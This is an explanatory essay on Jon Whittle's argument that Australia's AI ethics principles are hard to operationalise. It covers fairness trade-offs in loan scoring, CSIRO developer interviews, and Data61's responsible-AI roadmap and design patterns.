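# Jon Whittle on the gap between AI ethics principles and engineering practice

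## Australia's eight AI ethics principles and Whittle's objection

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of what AI systems should respect, such as fairness, privacy or human rights. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, report nearly a hundred sets of principles and guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies. Australia's eight principles date from 2019. Jon Whittle, a software engineering researcher, directed Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, from July 2020 to November 2025. In that job he argued that the hard part begins after everyone has agreed on the principles.

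At the Leading Innovation Summit in Sydney in late March 2023, Whittle said the eight principles are "actually quite difficult to operationalise into practice". To operationalise a principle is to turn it into specific steps, requirements, designs or tests that a development team can carry out and check. He said Data61 was therefore working to give technologists and software engineers "greater guidance, processes, tools to actually implement these". Both quotations come from InnovationAus' *Data61 puts AI ethics into practice*.

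This claim is fairly modest. Whittle did not call the principles wrong, useless, or impossible to apply. In The Brilliant's profile *Jon Whittle versus AI*, he credited Australia for being among the first countries to have an ethical framework.

### Where the principles came from

The text Whittle was criticising came partly from his own organisation, Data61, before he joined it. In April 2019 the federal industry department released a discussion paper that it had paid Data61 to write, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019). That paper listed a different set of eight principles. The first three were that a system must generate more benefits than costs, do no harm and comply with the law. The other five were privacy, fairness, transparency, contestability and accountability.

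The department then took more than 130 submissions and revised the list. It dropped the first three as separate principles and brought in wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety. (Information Age's *AI ethics framework being put to the test* described the two lists as only slightly different.) The final version came out on 7 November 2019 as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019). In brief:

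- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should do good for individuals, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy rights and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
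- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an AI system is dealing with them, and understand when it significantly affects them.
- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its output.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for each phase of a system's lifecycle, from design to use, and humans should be able to oversee it.

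All eight principles were voluntary. Karen Andrews, then the industry minister, announced in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* that five companies would test them: the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecoms company Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI.

Data61 had already raised Whittle's 2023 objection in 2019, when it wrote that "goals alone are not enough" and attached a toolkit of nine instruments to its principles, including impact assessments, outside reviews, regular monitoring and ways for people to appeal. Most of these are jobs for an organisation or a regulator more than for a programmer, but they were a start on the "how". The department's final text explains each principle in a few paragraphs and has nothing like the toolkit.

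Critics objected at once to the lack of detail. Anna Johnston of the consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019), who had co-written a scathing submission on the draft, complained that the department had replaced a long paper with a short list of "motherhood statements". Her complaint that the list lacked supporting material was a little unfair, since it came with explanatory paragraphs, but the only privacy technique they offer is "appropriate data anonymisation". Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus on launch day that the exercise was public relations and would not change what companies do. "They need to be specific about what they want people to do," he said.

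### What the developer of a loan system still has to decide

How much is missing is clearer in a specific case, such as a developer applying the fairness principle to software that scores loan applicants. Two of the five companies in the trial were banks, and *Banks, telcos join major government-led review into AI*, a report at the time in the trade publication Mi3, mentioned credit scoring and lending among the uses at stake.

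The department's explanation of fairness calls for consultation with the people a system may affect, equitable access and treatment, and compliance with anti-discrimination law, which already rules out some designs. It leaves any further decisions about fairness to the developer.

Developers first have to decide which groups to compare. The department names seven characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex, and says the list is not complete. Dawson and colleagues give a longer list of grounds in Australian law, including marital status and trade union activity. Developers have to decide whether to test all of these, and whether to test combinations, such as older women. If the bank holds no data on race, nobody can check directly for racial differences. Deleting race from the inputs does not rule out racial bias, because, as Dawson and colleagues point out, postcode, education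 and family history can stand in for race. But postcode may also help predict who repays a loan.

Developers must also choose how to measure fairness. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions, and some of them contradict each other. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 900 of those in group A and 800 of those in group B would repay it. A scoring system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90% of group A and 80% of group B. If fairness means equal approval rates, this result is unfair even though every decision is correct. To equalize the rates, the bank would have to refuse people in group A who would repay or lend to people in group B who would default.

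Real systems make mistakes, which creates another conflict. Suppose the system catches 60% of future defaulters in each group, and half of the people it refuses in each group are future defaulters, so a refusal means the same thing in both groups. In group A, the system then refuses 120 people, of whom 60 would have repaid, or about 7% of the 900 good borrowers. In group B, it refuses 240 people, of whom 120 would have repaid, or 15% of the 800 good borrowers. A reliable applicant from group B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused. As long as the repayment rates differ, the bank can equalize these wrongful refusal rates only if it lets the groups differ in either the share of defaulters it catches or the share of refusals that are correct.

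Something very similar happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the tool's maker, looked at the same data and answered that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Dawson and colleagues described the case in the discussion paper, so Data61 knew in 2019 that engineers could not simply carry out an instruction to "be fair".

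Suppose the developer picks wrongful refusals as the measure. Even this takes some estimation, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The department also gives no threshold for an acceptable gap. A difference between 7% and 15% looks bad, but one between 7% and 8% might be noise. Someone also has to settle the conflicts, including the one between fairness and profit. Dawson and colleagues thought government and society should consider how much freedom designers ought to have in resolving that conflict. Under the accountability principle, an identifiable person must answer for the outcome, but that could be the developer, the product manager or the bank's risk committee.

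Experienced people cannot avoid the problem just by being sensible. A CSIRO developer interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) said of a loan system that "it has to be the same no matter what is the population". "It" could mean the approval rate, the error rate or the cut-off score, and the bank in the example cannot equalise all three.

A team that had worked through these choices could write a requirement, meaning a statement of what the system must do or how well. For example, it could require that the estimated rate of wrongful refusals differ by at most two percentage points between men and women, that the team check this every quarter, and that a named executive approve any exception. A system can fail this requirement, but short of blatant discrimination, it is hard to say what would count as failing the fairness principle as the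 department wrote it. Whittle uses much the same test in his 2023 essay *What is responsible AI anyway*, where he asks whether an organisation's definition of responsible AI is "specific enough to be falsifiable".

### Why a software engineer would see it this way

Engineers go through this routine whenever a customer asks for software that is "secure" or "fast", and Whittle had spent years trying to extend it to softer goals. He began in automated theorem proving, then applied AI to software engineering at NASA, and later told Donnellan (2020) that he was interested in how to "engineer values and ethics into software products". At Monash University he led a lab called Operationalizing Human Values, and he co-wrote a research roadmap on the same theme, *Operationalizing human values in software* (Mougouei, Perera and colleagues, 2018). In *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering*,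 Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to real projects for not-for-profit customers, including an anxiety tracker for autistic adults. "Software engineers need concrete definitions to work with," they wrote. They took an abstract value such as reputation, restated it for the project ("will not embarrass me"), and derived requirements and design decisions from the restatement. In May 2022 Whittle gave a keynote at a workshop on software engineering for responsible AI, listed in ICSE's *SE4RAI 2022 Program* (2022) as "Why Software Engineers are the Key to Building AI Systems Responsibly".

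Whittle's position in the 2019 article also differs from Shetler's. He and his co-authors thought a universal definition of each value was probably impossible and not desirable, because values depend so much on context. On that view, the government would have been wrong to write a loan threshold into the fairness principle, which can stay general as long as each project has a method for making it specific.

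### The argument in steps

Whittle did not lay out his reasoning step by step in Sydney. Pieced together from the talk and from papers he co-wrote, it goes roughly like this:

1. The principles describe how things should turn out for the people an AI system affects.
2. Developers make many of the choices that determine how things turn out.
3. Developers cannot work out from the principles alone how to make those choices.
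4. So a company, or a country, can agree on the principles and go on building the same systems.

The text of the principles mostly supports the claim about outcomes. Sanderson and colleagues, including Whittle, observed that principles of this kind concentrate on users and affected people and much less on developers. But the department does briefly recommend monitoring and testing systems, looking for security vulnerabilities and hiring staff from varied backgrounds, which is closer to advice.

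The claim that developers' choices produce the outcomes is empirical and only partly true. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, another case in the Data61 paper, supports it. The company gave the tool ten years of information on job applicants in a male-dominated industry, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women". The choice of data produced a result that nobody had adopted as a policy. But a bank's managers set the profit target for a loan system, legislators set its legal limits, and a loan officer may overrule it. Better guidance for developers can improve only the decisions that developers make.

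The claim that developers cannot get from principle to choice rests on both the wording of the principles and the lack of guidance elsewhere. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, including Whittle, wrote in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022) that the principles "do not provide tangible advice", and the loan example supports this. That would matter less if developers could find the advice elsewhere. Doctors also work under very general principles, but they have long-standing professional norms and legal duties to fill in the detail. Zhu and colleagues, also including Whittle, say that AI has few such norms or duties, as the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had said earlier.

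Research had not filled the gap either, at least in software engineering. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019), from Whittle's Monash group, classified all 1,350 papers from four leading conferences and journals between 2015 and 2018 using a standard list of 58 human values. A paper counted only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software. Only 16% qualified, and 60% of the values had no papers at all. These figures are only suggestive, because the raters worked from titles, abstracts and keywords, many of the 58 values have little to do with AI ethics, and what researchers publish is a poor guide to what companies do.

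Zhu and colleagues accept that there are plenty of algorithms for fairness and privacy, but they object that these cover only the few properties that can be expressed mathematically, are hard for non-specialists to follow, and have no connection to the way teams design software. In the loan case, a fairness toolkit will calculate any measure the developer likes, but the developer still has to choose which one to use.

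Even if all of this is right, it does not show that Whittle's remedy would work. Whether guidance, processes and tools would change the systems people build is a separate empirical question, and incentives are the main reason to doubt that they would. A bank that prefers profit to fairness can ignore a voluntary toolkit as easily as a voluntary principle. Shetler made a similar point in 2019. Whittle himself told The Brilliant that economics largely drives the design of AI systems at the moment, and in 2019 he and his co-authors wrote that technical solutions for human values must go together with non-technical ones, possibly including new law. So the tools are best read as necessary but not sufficient. Whether they are necessary depends on whether working developers do get stuck between the principle and the design. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, as CSIRO did with 21 of its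 own scientists and engineers in early 2021.

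## What CSIRO's AI developers said in 2021

CSIRO's scientists and engineers build AI systems for work in health, agriculture, biosecurity and the environment. Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 of them between February and April 2021 and published the final version of the study in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* in 2023.

The researchers called for volunteers across the agency, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and stopped when further interviews seemed to bring no new perspectives. Each participant received a summary of the eight principles beforehand and picked the three or four most relevant to their work. For each principle picked, the interviewers asked how it had come up, what the participant had done about it, and what tools or processes would help. They also asked about ethical issues that the principles did not cover. The interviews were semi-structured,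 with set questions but room to follow up on the answers. They lasted 22 to 59 minutes, with a median of 37. The researchers then coded the transcripts by attaching each relevant remark to the principle it fitted best.

Two other papers that Whittle co-wrote draw on the same interviews. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) and *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson and colleagues) each report 21 interviews at CSIRO, with the same range of lengths, the same median and many of the same quotations. The first also gives the same count for every principle. The three papers therefore cover 21 interviews in total, not 63. The two companion papers sort the remarks by stage of development instead of by principle, which brings out a few extra points.

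### Which principles came up

| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 | 90% |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 | 86% |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 | 81% |
| Accountability | 13 | 62% |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 11 | 52% |
| Fairness | 10 | 48% |
| Contestability | 8 | 38% |
| Human-centred values | 3 | 14% |

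These counts roughly show which principles the developers found relevant. They add up to 99, or almost five per interview, but each person chose only three or four, so the counts must also include principles that came up in passing.

The study relied only on interviews, so these counts do not measure how well anyone complied with the principles. The 19 people who talked about reliability may have built unreliable systems, and the 18 who did not mention human-centred values may have respected people's autonomy.

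The low counts also partly reflect what CSIRO works on. Ten participants worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Forecasting grass yields, for example, doesn't involve decisions about individuals the way assessing loan applications does. One participant was unsure what fairness would mean for a system that makes no decisions directly affecting people, and another thought human-centred values mattered less where nobody interacts with the system directly. Human-centred values came up largely in projects with Indigenous communities.

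Reliability, safety and security are near the top of the table, and Lu and colleagues point out that software engineers have studied them for decades. Developers may have thought most about the principles they already had methods for, which would fit Whittle's argument. But the table can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that an unreliable system is a problem in every field.

### Trade-offs between principles

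Sanderson and colleagues single out trade-offs, where doing more for one principle or goal means doing less for another, as a notable challenge. The most familiar one in the interviews was between privacy and usable data. Models generally improve with more and richer data, but using more data makes privacy harder to protect. One participant called this "the real challenge that we are always dealing with".

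The obvious privacy protections all have drawbacks. A team can remove names and other identifying details, but participants were unsure how that affects the resulting model. It can also replace individual records with aggregates such as district averages, but these hide variation that the model may need. One participant avoided the problem by choosing to work on data with no privacy concerns. Another asked potential customers about data access early because the answer could decide whether the project went ahead.

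Participants also suggested two more technical methods. One was federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that several organisations keep to themselves. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. A participant who worked on genomics liked the idea because research institutions could collaborate without handing over their data. Genomics software already split the genome across several machines, the participant said, "not because it's safer, but because it's more efficient."

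Keeping the records at home does not solve everything, because a finished model can leak information. An outsider may be able to work out whether a particular person was in the training data, or fill in missing facts about them. Differential privacy limits this by ensuring that no one person's record affects the result very much. Formally, take any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. The method must satisfy

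P(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the record),

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have some disease, with ε set at 0.1. No result can then become more than about 11% likelier because of one patient's record. To get this guarantee, the standard method adds noise that averages about 10 patients in one direction or the other. That hardly matters if the true count is 10,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. One participant had the same worry about machine-learning models.

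Another trade-off was between accuracy and explainability. A participant working on clinical systems said their team had sometimes chosen a slightly less accurate model because its reasoning was easier to explain. At the team's first meeting with stakeholders, nobody asked how accurate the algorithm was. The stakeholders wanted to see the interface and some patients' risk profiles. Another participant thought explainability was "just temporary to establish the risk profile", and unnecessary once a system had proved that it worked most of the time. That may be good enough for a system that maps weeds, but it is little help to a reliable borrower whom a bank's system has wrongly refused.

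Narrow training data can also conflict with fairness. A medical research team may use data from only one ethnic group because less variation makes a pattern easier to find. One participant said "it comes only later to see if that signal is applicable" to other groups. Sanderson and colleagues suggest explicitly limiting the conditions in which such a system operates. This is safer than using it on everyone, but people outside those limits don't benefit from it. Another option is to balance the data by discarding records from over-represented groups, but the genomics participant called this "a very crude approach" because those records may contain subtle differences that matter.

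When principles conflicted like this, developers usually followed one and overrode the other, according to Lu and colleagues, when they could have worked out a balance and let stakeholders make the final decision. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that weighing these risks "should not fall to the designers and developers of AI systems alone". They call for support from organisations, professional codes, regulation and legal accountability.

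Whittle calls for better guidance and tools. A good tool could show a developer how much accuracy would be lost at a given level of privacy, but the developer should not decide alone whether patients should accept a less accurate diagnosis in return for more privacy.

### How developers read the principles

Participants received a summary that defined transparency (people know when an AI system significantly affects them) separately from explainability (what the system does and why), but most of them talked about explainability. When they did discuss transparency, they often meant scientific transparency, such as publishing source code so that others can reproduce a result. A developer of loan software who thought the same way might give bank staff a careful breakdown of every score without thinking to tell applicants that software had scored them.

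This counts slightly against the view that developers mainly lack detail, since they had the definition in front of them and passed over it. The problem seems to be at least partly that one heading combines two different jobs.

Privacy and security also share a heading, but they are separate tasks in practice. Security mostly requires ordinary good practice in building and running software. A model can reveal whose data was in a database even if the database itself is secure, so protecting privacy in AI often requires special methods such as differential privacy, which can make the model worse.

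Some participants were similarly confused about contestability. One treated it as the ability to interpret the system's decisions. Another pointed to the logs kept by autonomous systems, which could settle a complaint that a drone had collected data where it should not have. Logs and explanations would help someone challenge a decision, but neither provides a process for doing so.

The participants disagreed about accountability. One thought that the creators of a technology are as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said this did not apply to projects still in research and development. A third said that whether a system still works in ten years is out of the developers' control and "we shouldn't really care about it". Developers had some reason to feel powerless. One participant had built a system to make recommendations on criteria agreed with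 the client, but the client ignored them and based its decisions on other criteria. The accountability principle does not specify how to divide responsibility between developer and client.

Several interviewees also noted that the principles give no guidance on which uses of AI to refuse. Two raised facial recognition and technologies with both civilian and military uses. "Everybody has a comfort line," one said, and it had nothing to do with privacy or fairness. A team could build an accurate, secure and well-documented surveillance system that some of its members still think nobody should build.

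Lu and colleagues report that teams tended to assess ethical risks once, at a particular step, even though some AI systems keep learning after release. Teams also often treated wellbeing as a reason for doing the project, without making it a requirement that anyone could check. The grass forecaster, for example, felt good about helping the environment, but that didn't establish whether the forecast had helped.

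### What the researchers proposed

Sanderson and colleagues propose keeping the principles and attaching "design notes" to each one, with suggestions for developers to consider as they design and build a system. Some of these notes are almost requirements already. For reliability, they suggest that a system refuse to answer, or mark its answer as unreliable, when the input differs greatly from the training data. Once a team had decided how large a difference should count, it could write a test for this in an afternoon.

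For fairness, they suggest that the project team, clients and stakeholders discuss the right definition and measure at the start. This settles when to make the decision and who should take part, but a bank would still have to choose whether to equalise approval rates or rates of wrongful refusal. The suggestion fits Whittle's earlier view that a value needs a definition for each project.

The notes would also split three of the merged principles, separating privacy from security, transparency from explainability, and reliability from safety, so developers would work from eleven headings instead of eight. This directly addresses the misreading of transparency and is probably the easiest of the proposals to carry out.

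Another proposal is a reproducibility checklist, recording what someone would need to reproduce a system's output:

- how the team cleaned and scaled the data, and turned categories into numbers
- what it did about bias and about variables that correlate with each other
- which algorithms, settings and prediction variables it chose

An auditor of the loan system could use this to see that the team had kept postcode as an input, but would still need another basis for deciding whether that was fair.

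The researchers recommend that organisations offer training in the principles through seminars or online courses, set a policy on permissible uses of AI, and write a data plan at the start of each project that identifies which principles apply. Only the policy deals with the "comfort line", because design advice cannot settle whether an engineer should take on a military contract.

These are sensible suggestions, but they are only suggestions. The researchers did not give design notes to any team and see what happened.

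### What the interviews can support

Interviews like these are useful for finding out that a problem exists. If most of 21 people talk about explainability just after being given a definition of transparency, the wording can mislead capable developers. They are much less useful for estimating how common a problem is elsewhere.

All the participants worked for one public research agency, and all had volunteered or been suggested by a colleague. People who volunteer to talk about AI ethics probably care about it more than average. The participants were also fairly senior, with 12 of the 21 leading a team or group. Several mentioned getting approval from a human research ethics committee, which a programmer at a bank or a startup would rarely have to do. The interviewers asked everyone what tools or processes would be useful, so it is not surprising that participants suggested some.

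Sanderson and colleagues accept that their participants may not represent AI developers in general. They argue that the study "can be relevant to many" researchers and development teams because the interviewees had various roles and levels of expertise, and worked in many research areas for both internal and external customers. That seems reasonable. Lu and colleagues went further, writing that they believed the study was "generalisable to most AI system development teams". The evidence does not support that claim, because interviewing people in different jobs within CSIRO reveals little about companies with different incentives.

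The interviews also took place more than a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The participants mostly described models that teams had trained themselves, using data they had collected or negotiated for. Many developers now build on a large model from another company and cannot fill in the first line of the reproducibility checklist for it.

For Whittle's argument, though, the study's biggest limitation is that it compared no groups. To find out whether concrete guidance helps, researchers would need to compare the systems built by teams with it and teams without it. The CSIRO study shows that developers struggled with principles, but not whether they would have struggled less with design notes.

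### Evidence from other developers

Many studies outside CSIRO report the same complaint about abstraction. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies involving people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 100 of them described guidance, policies or tools as too abstract to apply to real AI development. The review includes the CSIRO study, but one paper makes little difference to that count.

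More than 120 papers, however, mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. These tallies suggest that many developers would lack the time to follow even perfect guidance, though they do not measure which problem does more harm. The review also has the CSIRO study's main weakness on a larger scale, since 106 of the papers used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most studies looked at traditional machine learning, with little on generative AI.

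Deng and colleagues report progress. Before 2022, developers had often never heard of the software toolkits for checking fairness, but studies since 2023 find that many use and adapt them. In one of the studies they reviewed, however, many practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. The review also cites research finding that Australia's principles had shaped local practitioners' awareness of AI ethics.

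An older experiment comes closer to testing whether a general ethical text changes decisions. NC State (2018) reported that researchers gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing. This had no observed effect compared with a control group. The result supports Whittle's doubts about general statements, though answering questions about a scenario is different from building a system under a deadline. The experiment did not test his claim about practical guidance.

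Some researchers think the idea of a gap between principles and practice is misleading. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, did fieldwork with three startups and found that the startups developed their principles and practices together, and that both changed over time. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people working on AI against human trafficking, including police, researchers, and people from companies and survivor support groups. The interviewees often had real ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions shaped which concerns they noticed and acted on. Choices that look technical can also be ethical. For example, developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work.

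Both studies are small, and neither shows that practical guidance is useless, but they make it harder to believe that someone can work out what a principle means in advance and give it to developers as instructions. In the CSIRO interviews, for example, a participant on an Indigenous-focused project said the team had made its biases explicit and deliberately tried to make the AI "really biased to an Indigenous group", so that it would reflect that group's view of the world. A developer who followed a standard design note on removing bias would have got that project wrong.

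## The 2022 roadmap for turning principles into software

Design notes like those Sanderson and colleagues proposed help a developer with one principle at a time. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for the whole job, from regulation down to the parts of a program. Qinghua Lu led the Data61 team that wrote it, and Whittle was the fourth of five authors. The team searched five research databases and picked out 159 studies that offered concrete solutions.

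Like Zhu and colleagues in 2021, Whittle and his coauthors argue that most earlier work offers either principles or algorithms, and that problems can arise in many places that neither covers. For example, a loan model might pass every fairness check while branch staff overrule it only for customers they know.

The list of industry tools in a follow-up paper, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), mostly supports this diagnosis. It covers 40 tools and guides from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon, and gives the principles each one addresses. Nineteen address explainability, ten privacy and nine fairness. Only two address contestability and one accountability, and none addresses human-centred values or wellbeing.

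The roadmap uses seven principles adapted from a Harvard study instead of Australia's eight, but the two lists are similar. The seven combine wellbeing and human values into one principle, and use the name "human control of technology" for what Australia calls contestability.

### Governance, process and system design

The roadmap has three parts. One of them, governance, covers the rules and structures that hold people to the principles at the industry, organisation and team levels. Governments could adopt something like a building code for AI software, or let companies try new products for a limited time under relaxed rules, as Singapore did with self-driving cars. An organisation could set up an ethics committee and write responsible AI into the chief executive's contract and performance reviews. A team could include an ethicist. The change to the chief executive's contract is the most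 interesting of these because, unlike better guidance for programmers, it changes someone's incentives.

The second part follows the development process through five stages:

- Requirements: teams often leave ethical requirements out or state them as broad project goals. They should make them measurable where they sensibly can.
- Design: a team can let the system decide alone less often, limit how many people a bad decision reaches, or make decisions reversible.
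- Implementation: developers should check the outside software services they use for problems such as privacy breaches.
- Testing: each principle needs acceptance tests, which check whether a finished system meets its requirements, with explicit criteria for passing.
- Operation: a team can release a new version to a small group first and keep checking its effects afterwards.

The third part deals with the design of the system itself, including all the ordinary software around the AI model.

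Lu and colleagues also sort the principles into the two kinds of requirement that software engineers already use. Functional requirements state what a system must do, and non-functional ones state how well it must do it. The non-functional group includes privacy, safety and security, fairness, and human values. Engineers can treat these as qualities of the whole system, much as they treat speed, measuring some and using established designs for others.

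Transparency and explainability, human control, and accountability belong to the functional group because a team can build a feature for each. One feature explains a decision, another lets a person challenge it, and a third traces who was responsible for each stage of the work.

Starting with features is practical because a project manager can schedule them. But a feature can still be useless. A bank could add a button for challenging a loan refusal and then take eight months to reply. The contestability principle requires a timely process, so the system also needs a non-functional requirement, such as a reply within ten working days.

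### Four patterns and their drawbacks

For system design, Lu and colleagues offer design patterns (reusable solutions to recurring problems) and describe their benefits and drawbacks.

An AI mode switcher lets a user or operator turn the AI part of a system on and off. It can include an emergency stop, a way to override individual decisions, and a fallback that returns the system to its earlier state. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* gives the example of Baidu's self-driving minibus, where a staff member can take over by braking. Once the AI is off, the system depends on whatever replaces it, so the switch is of little use to a hospital that has stopped training staff to assess patients by hand. The pattern also suits real-time systems poorly, because repeated switching can disrupt them. One CSIRO interviewee worried that a drone might not respond when its remote pilot flicked the switch.

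An ethical black box works like an aircraft's flight recorder. It continuously records what the system sensed, what it decided, what the operator did and what happened next, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The roadmap lists slower performance and more development work as drawbacks. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists privacy instead. Privacy seems the bigger problem in a hospital, where a full record of the system's inputs would contain a lot of information about patients.

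A co-versioning registry records which versions of the data, code, settings and model a team used together. If a system starts behaving oddly in March, the team can look up what changed in February. Teams most need the registry for complex systems that change often, but CSIRO's *Multi-Level Co-Versioning* notes that it is hard to capture every dependency in such systems. The only drawback the roadmap mentions is the cost of storage.

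A continuous validator checks a running system against its requirements and sends an alert when something goes wrong. Lu and colleagues want it to check outcomes as well as outputs. In the loan case, the output is a credit score, and the outcome is what happens to the applicant. The validator's stated drawback is that it is difficult to use for ethical risks that are hard to quantify. The commercial products listed in CSIRO's *Continuous RAI Validator* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI) mainly monitor bias, poor data or declining model performance, which are useful to track but closer to outputs than to outcomes.

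### Contestability in a clinical risk tool

One CSIRO interviewee, whom Sanderson and colleagues call P18, described a clinical tool that flagged high-risk patients for further review. Clinicians could still add patients the tool had not flagged. P18 gave this as an example of contestability.

This example shows how a team could build on that override, with invented numbers and an otherwise invented design. Suppose the tool scores 1,000 patients a month and flags 100 of them.

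1. The team writes a requirement: a clinician can add any of the 900 unflagged patients to the review list within one minute, and the patient gets a review within five working days, just like a flagged patient.
2. Developers build the override, a button marked "add to review" with a box for the reason. This is a small version of the AI mode switcher.
3. The system logs each use of the button, with the time, the clinician, the reason, the patient's score, the version of the model and, later, the result of the review. The log does the job of the black box and can leave out most of the patient's record.
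4. Before release, testers create 20 fictional patients with low scores and ask clinicians to add them. The system passes if all 20 reach the list within a minute, have complete log entries and are still on the list the next morning.
5. After release, a validator counts the overrides each month and alerts the team if the number is unusually high or low.

The check on the next morning matters because the software might rebuild the review list from the risk scores every night. All 20 patients would then disappear from the list, and a test that only checked whether the button worked would miss the problem.

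The alert needs limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose clinicians normally add 2% of the 900 unflagged patients, or 18 a month. If each patient has the same independent 2% chance of being added, the standard deviation is √(900 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.2. Limits three standard deviations from the average would trigger an alert below 6 or above 30 overrides a month.

Suppose clinicians add 40 patients in April. The log shows that 25 of them are over 80 and that the jump began with a new version of the model. The registry shows that the new training data included very few people of that age. The team can go back to the old version while it retrains the model. Without the log and the registry, the team would know only that clinicians had started disagreeing with the model.

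A fall to three overrides would be harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or clinicians may have become too busy to check it. Sanderson and colleagues suggest recording which of a system's suggestions users follow, and one interviewee wanted to compare the results when users did and did not follow them. That would help here, but it would not cover the 882 patients in a normal month whom neither the tool nor a clinician picks out. If both miss someone, no override appears in the log. To find the missed patients, the hospital would have to review a random sample of the 882 or follow up on who later became ill.

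The example also leaves a gap in contestability, which is meant for the people a system significantly affects. Here those people are the patients, but P18's override is for clinicians. A patient who doesn't know that software helps choose who gets a review cannot challenge it. The team would need another requirement, perhaps that the hospital tells patients about the tool and answers any request for a review within five working days. Sanderson and colleagues similarly suggest giving people information on how to contest an output along with the output itself. They also advise teams to check whether a tool that supports diagnosis or treatment needs regulatory approval.

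### The catalogue, the book and Whittle's essay

The roadmap called for a catalogue of patterns, and most of the same researchers produced one later in 2022. Lu and colleagues drew it from 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other sources outside academic publishing. This time they based their search terms on Australia's eight principles. The online version, CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, also maps the patterns to the European Union's AI Act and an international standard for managing AI. In *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023), Lu, Luo and colleagues applied the catalogue to chatbots.

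In the catalogue paper, Lu and colleagues complain that without guidance on best practices, practitioners have "nothing much beyond truisms". Some of the catalogue's 24 governance patterns, such as "diverse team" and "stakeholder engagement", are close to truisms themselves. Others are much more specific, such as the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components with the version and supplier of each.

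Even the specific patterns only give the team a method for making a principle concrete. The team still has to work out most of the content, including the hardest decision. CSIRO's *RAI Acceptance Testing* recommends testable criteria for each principle and suggests appointing someone to lead the tests, but the loan developer would still have to choose a measure of fairness.

Whittle, Lu and two colleagues brought the patterns to a wider audience in *Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a book published in December 2023 with an appendix of governance, process and product patterns. CSIRO's page for the book describes it as a guide for decision-makers as well as programmers, covering the AI part of a system and the much larger body of software around it.

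Whittle gave a short version of the roadmap in a 2023 essay on responsible AI for ATSE, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. He uses the same division into governance, process and product, and compares responsible AI to a chain that fails at its weakest link. Under process, he asks whether an organisation's definition is "specific enough to be falsifiable".

Unlike "Our tool respects clinical judgement", the clinical requirement is falsifiable, because three missing patients would be enough to show that the system had failed it. But a falsifiable requirement can still be a poor one. For example, the hospital could meet a requirement that the log record every override without ever reading the log.

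Whittle says the broader effects of AI on society are arguably more important than the risks within a particular system, and calls them "the hardest risks to manage". His examples include the environmental cost of running ChatGPT and the low-paid workers in Africa who labelled violent and racist text to help train it. Good engineering, such as adding an override button, doesn't address these problems, so he recommends systems thinking and advice from people outside technology, such as lawyers and anthropologists. This advice is sensible, but much less specific than what he asks of an organisation's definition.

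### Whether the patterns reduce harm

The roadmap is a collection of methods, and the review could include a study that presented a solution even if no one had shown that the solution helped. The catalogue has the same limitation. Its "known uses" show that a company has built something similar, which is some evidence that a pattern is practical but not that it prevents harm. Tesla's Autopilot is listed as a known use of the mode switcher because drivers can turn its features on and off, but that isn't evidence that they do so in time. The page on the validator includes the claim that ChatGPT can "reliably evaluate" its own made-up answers, without supporting figures.

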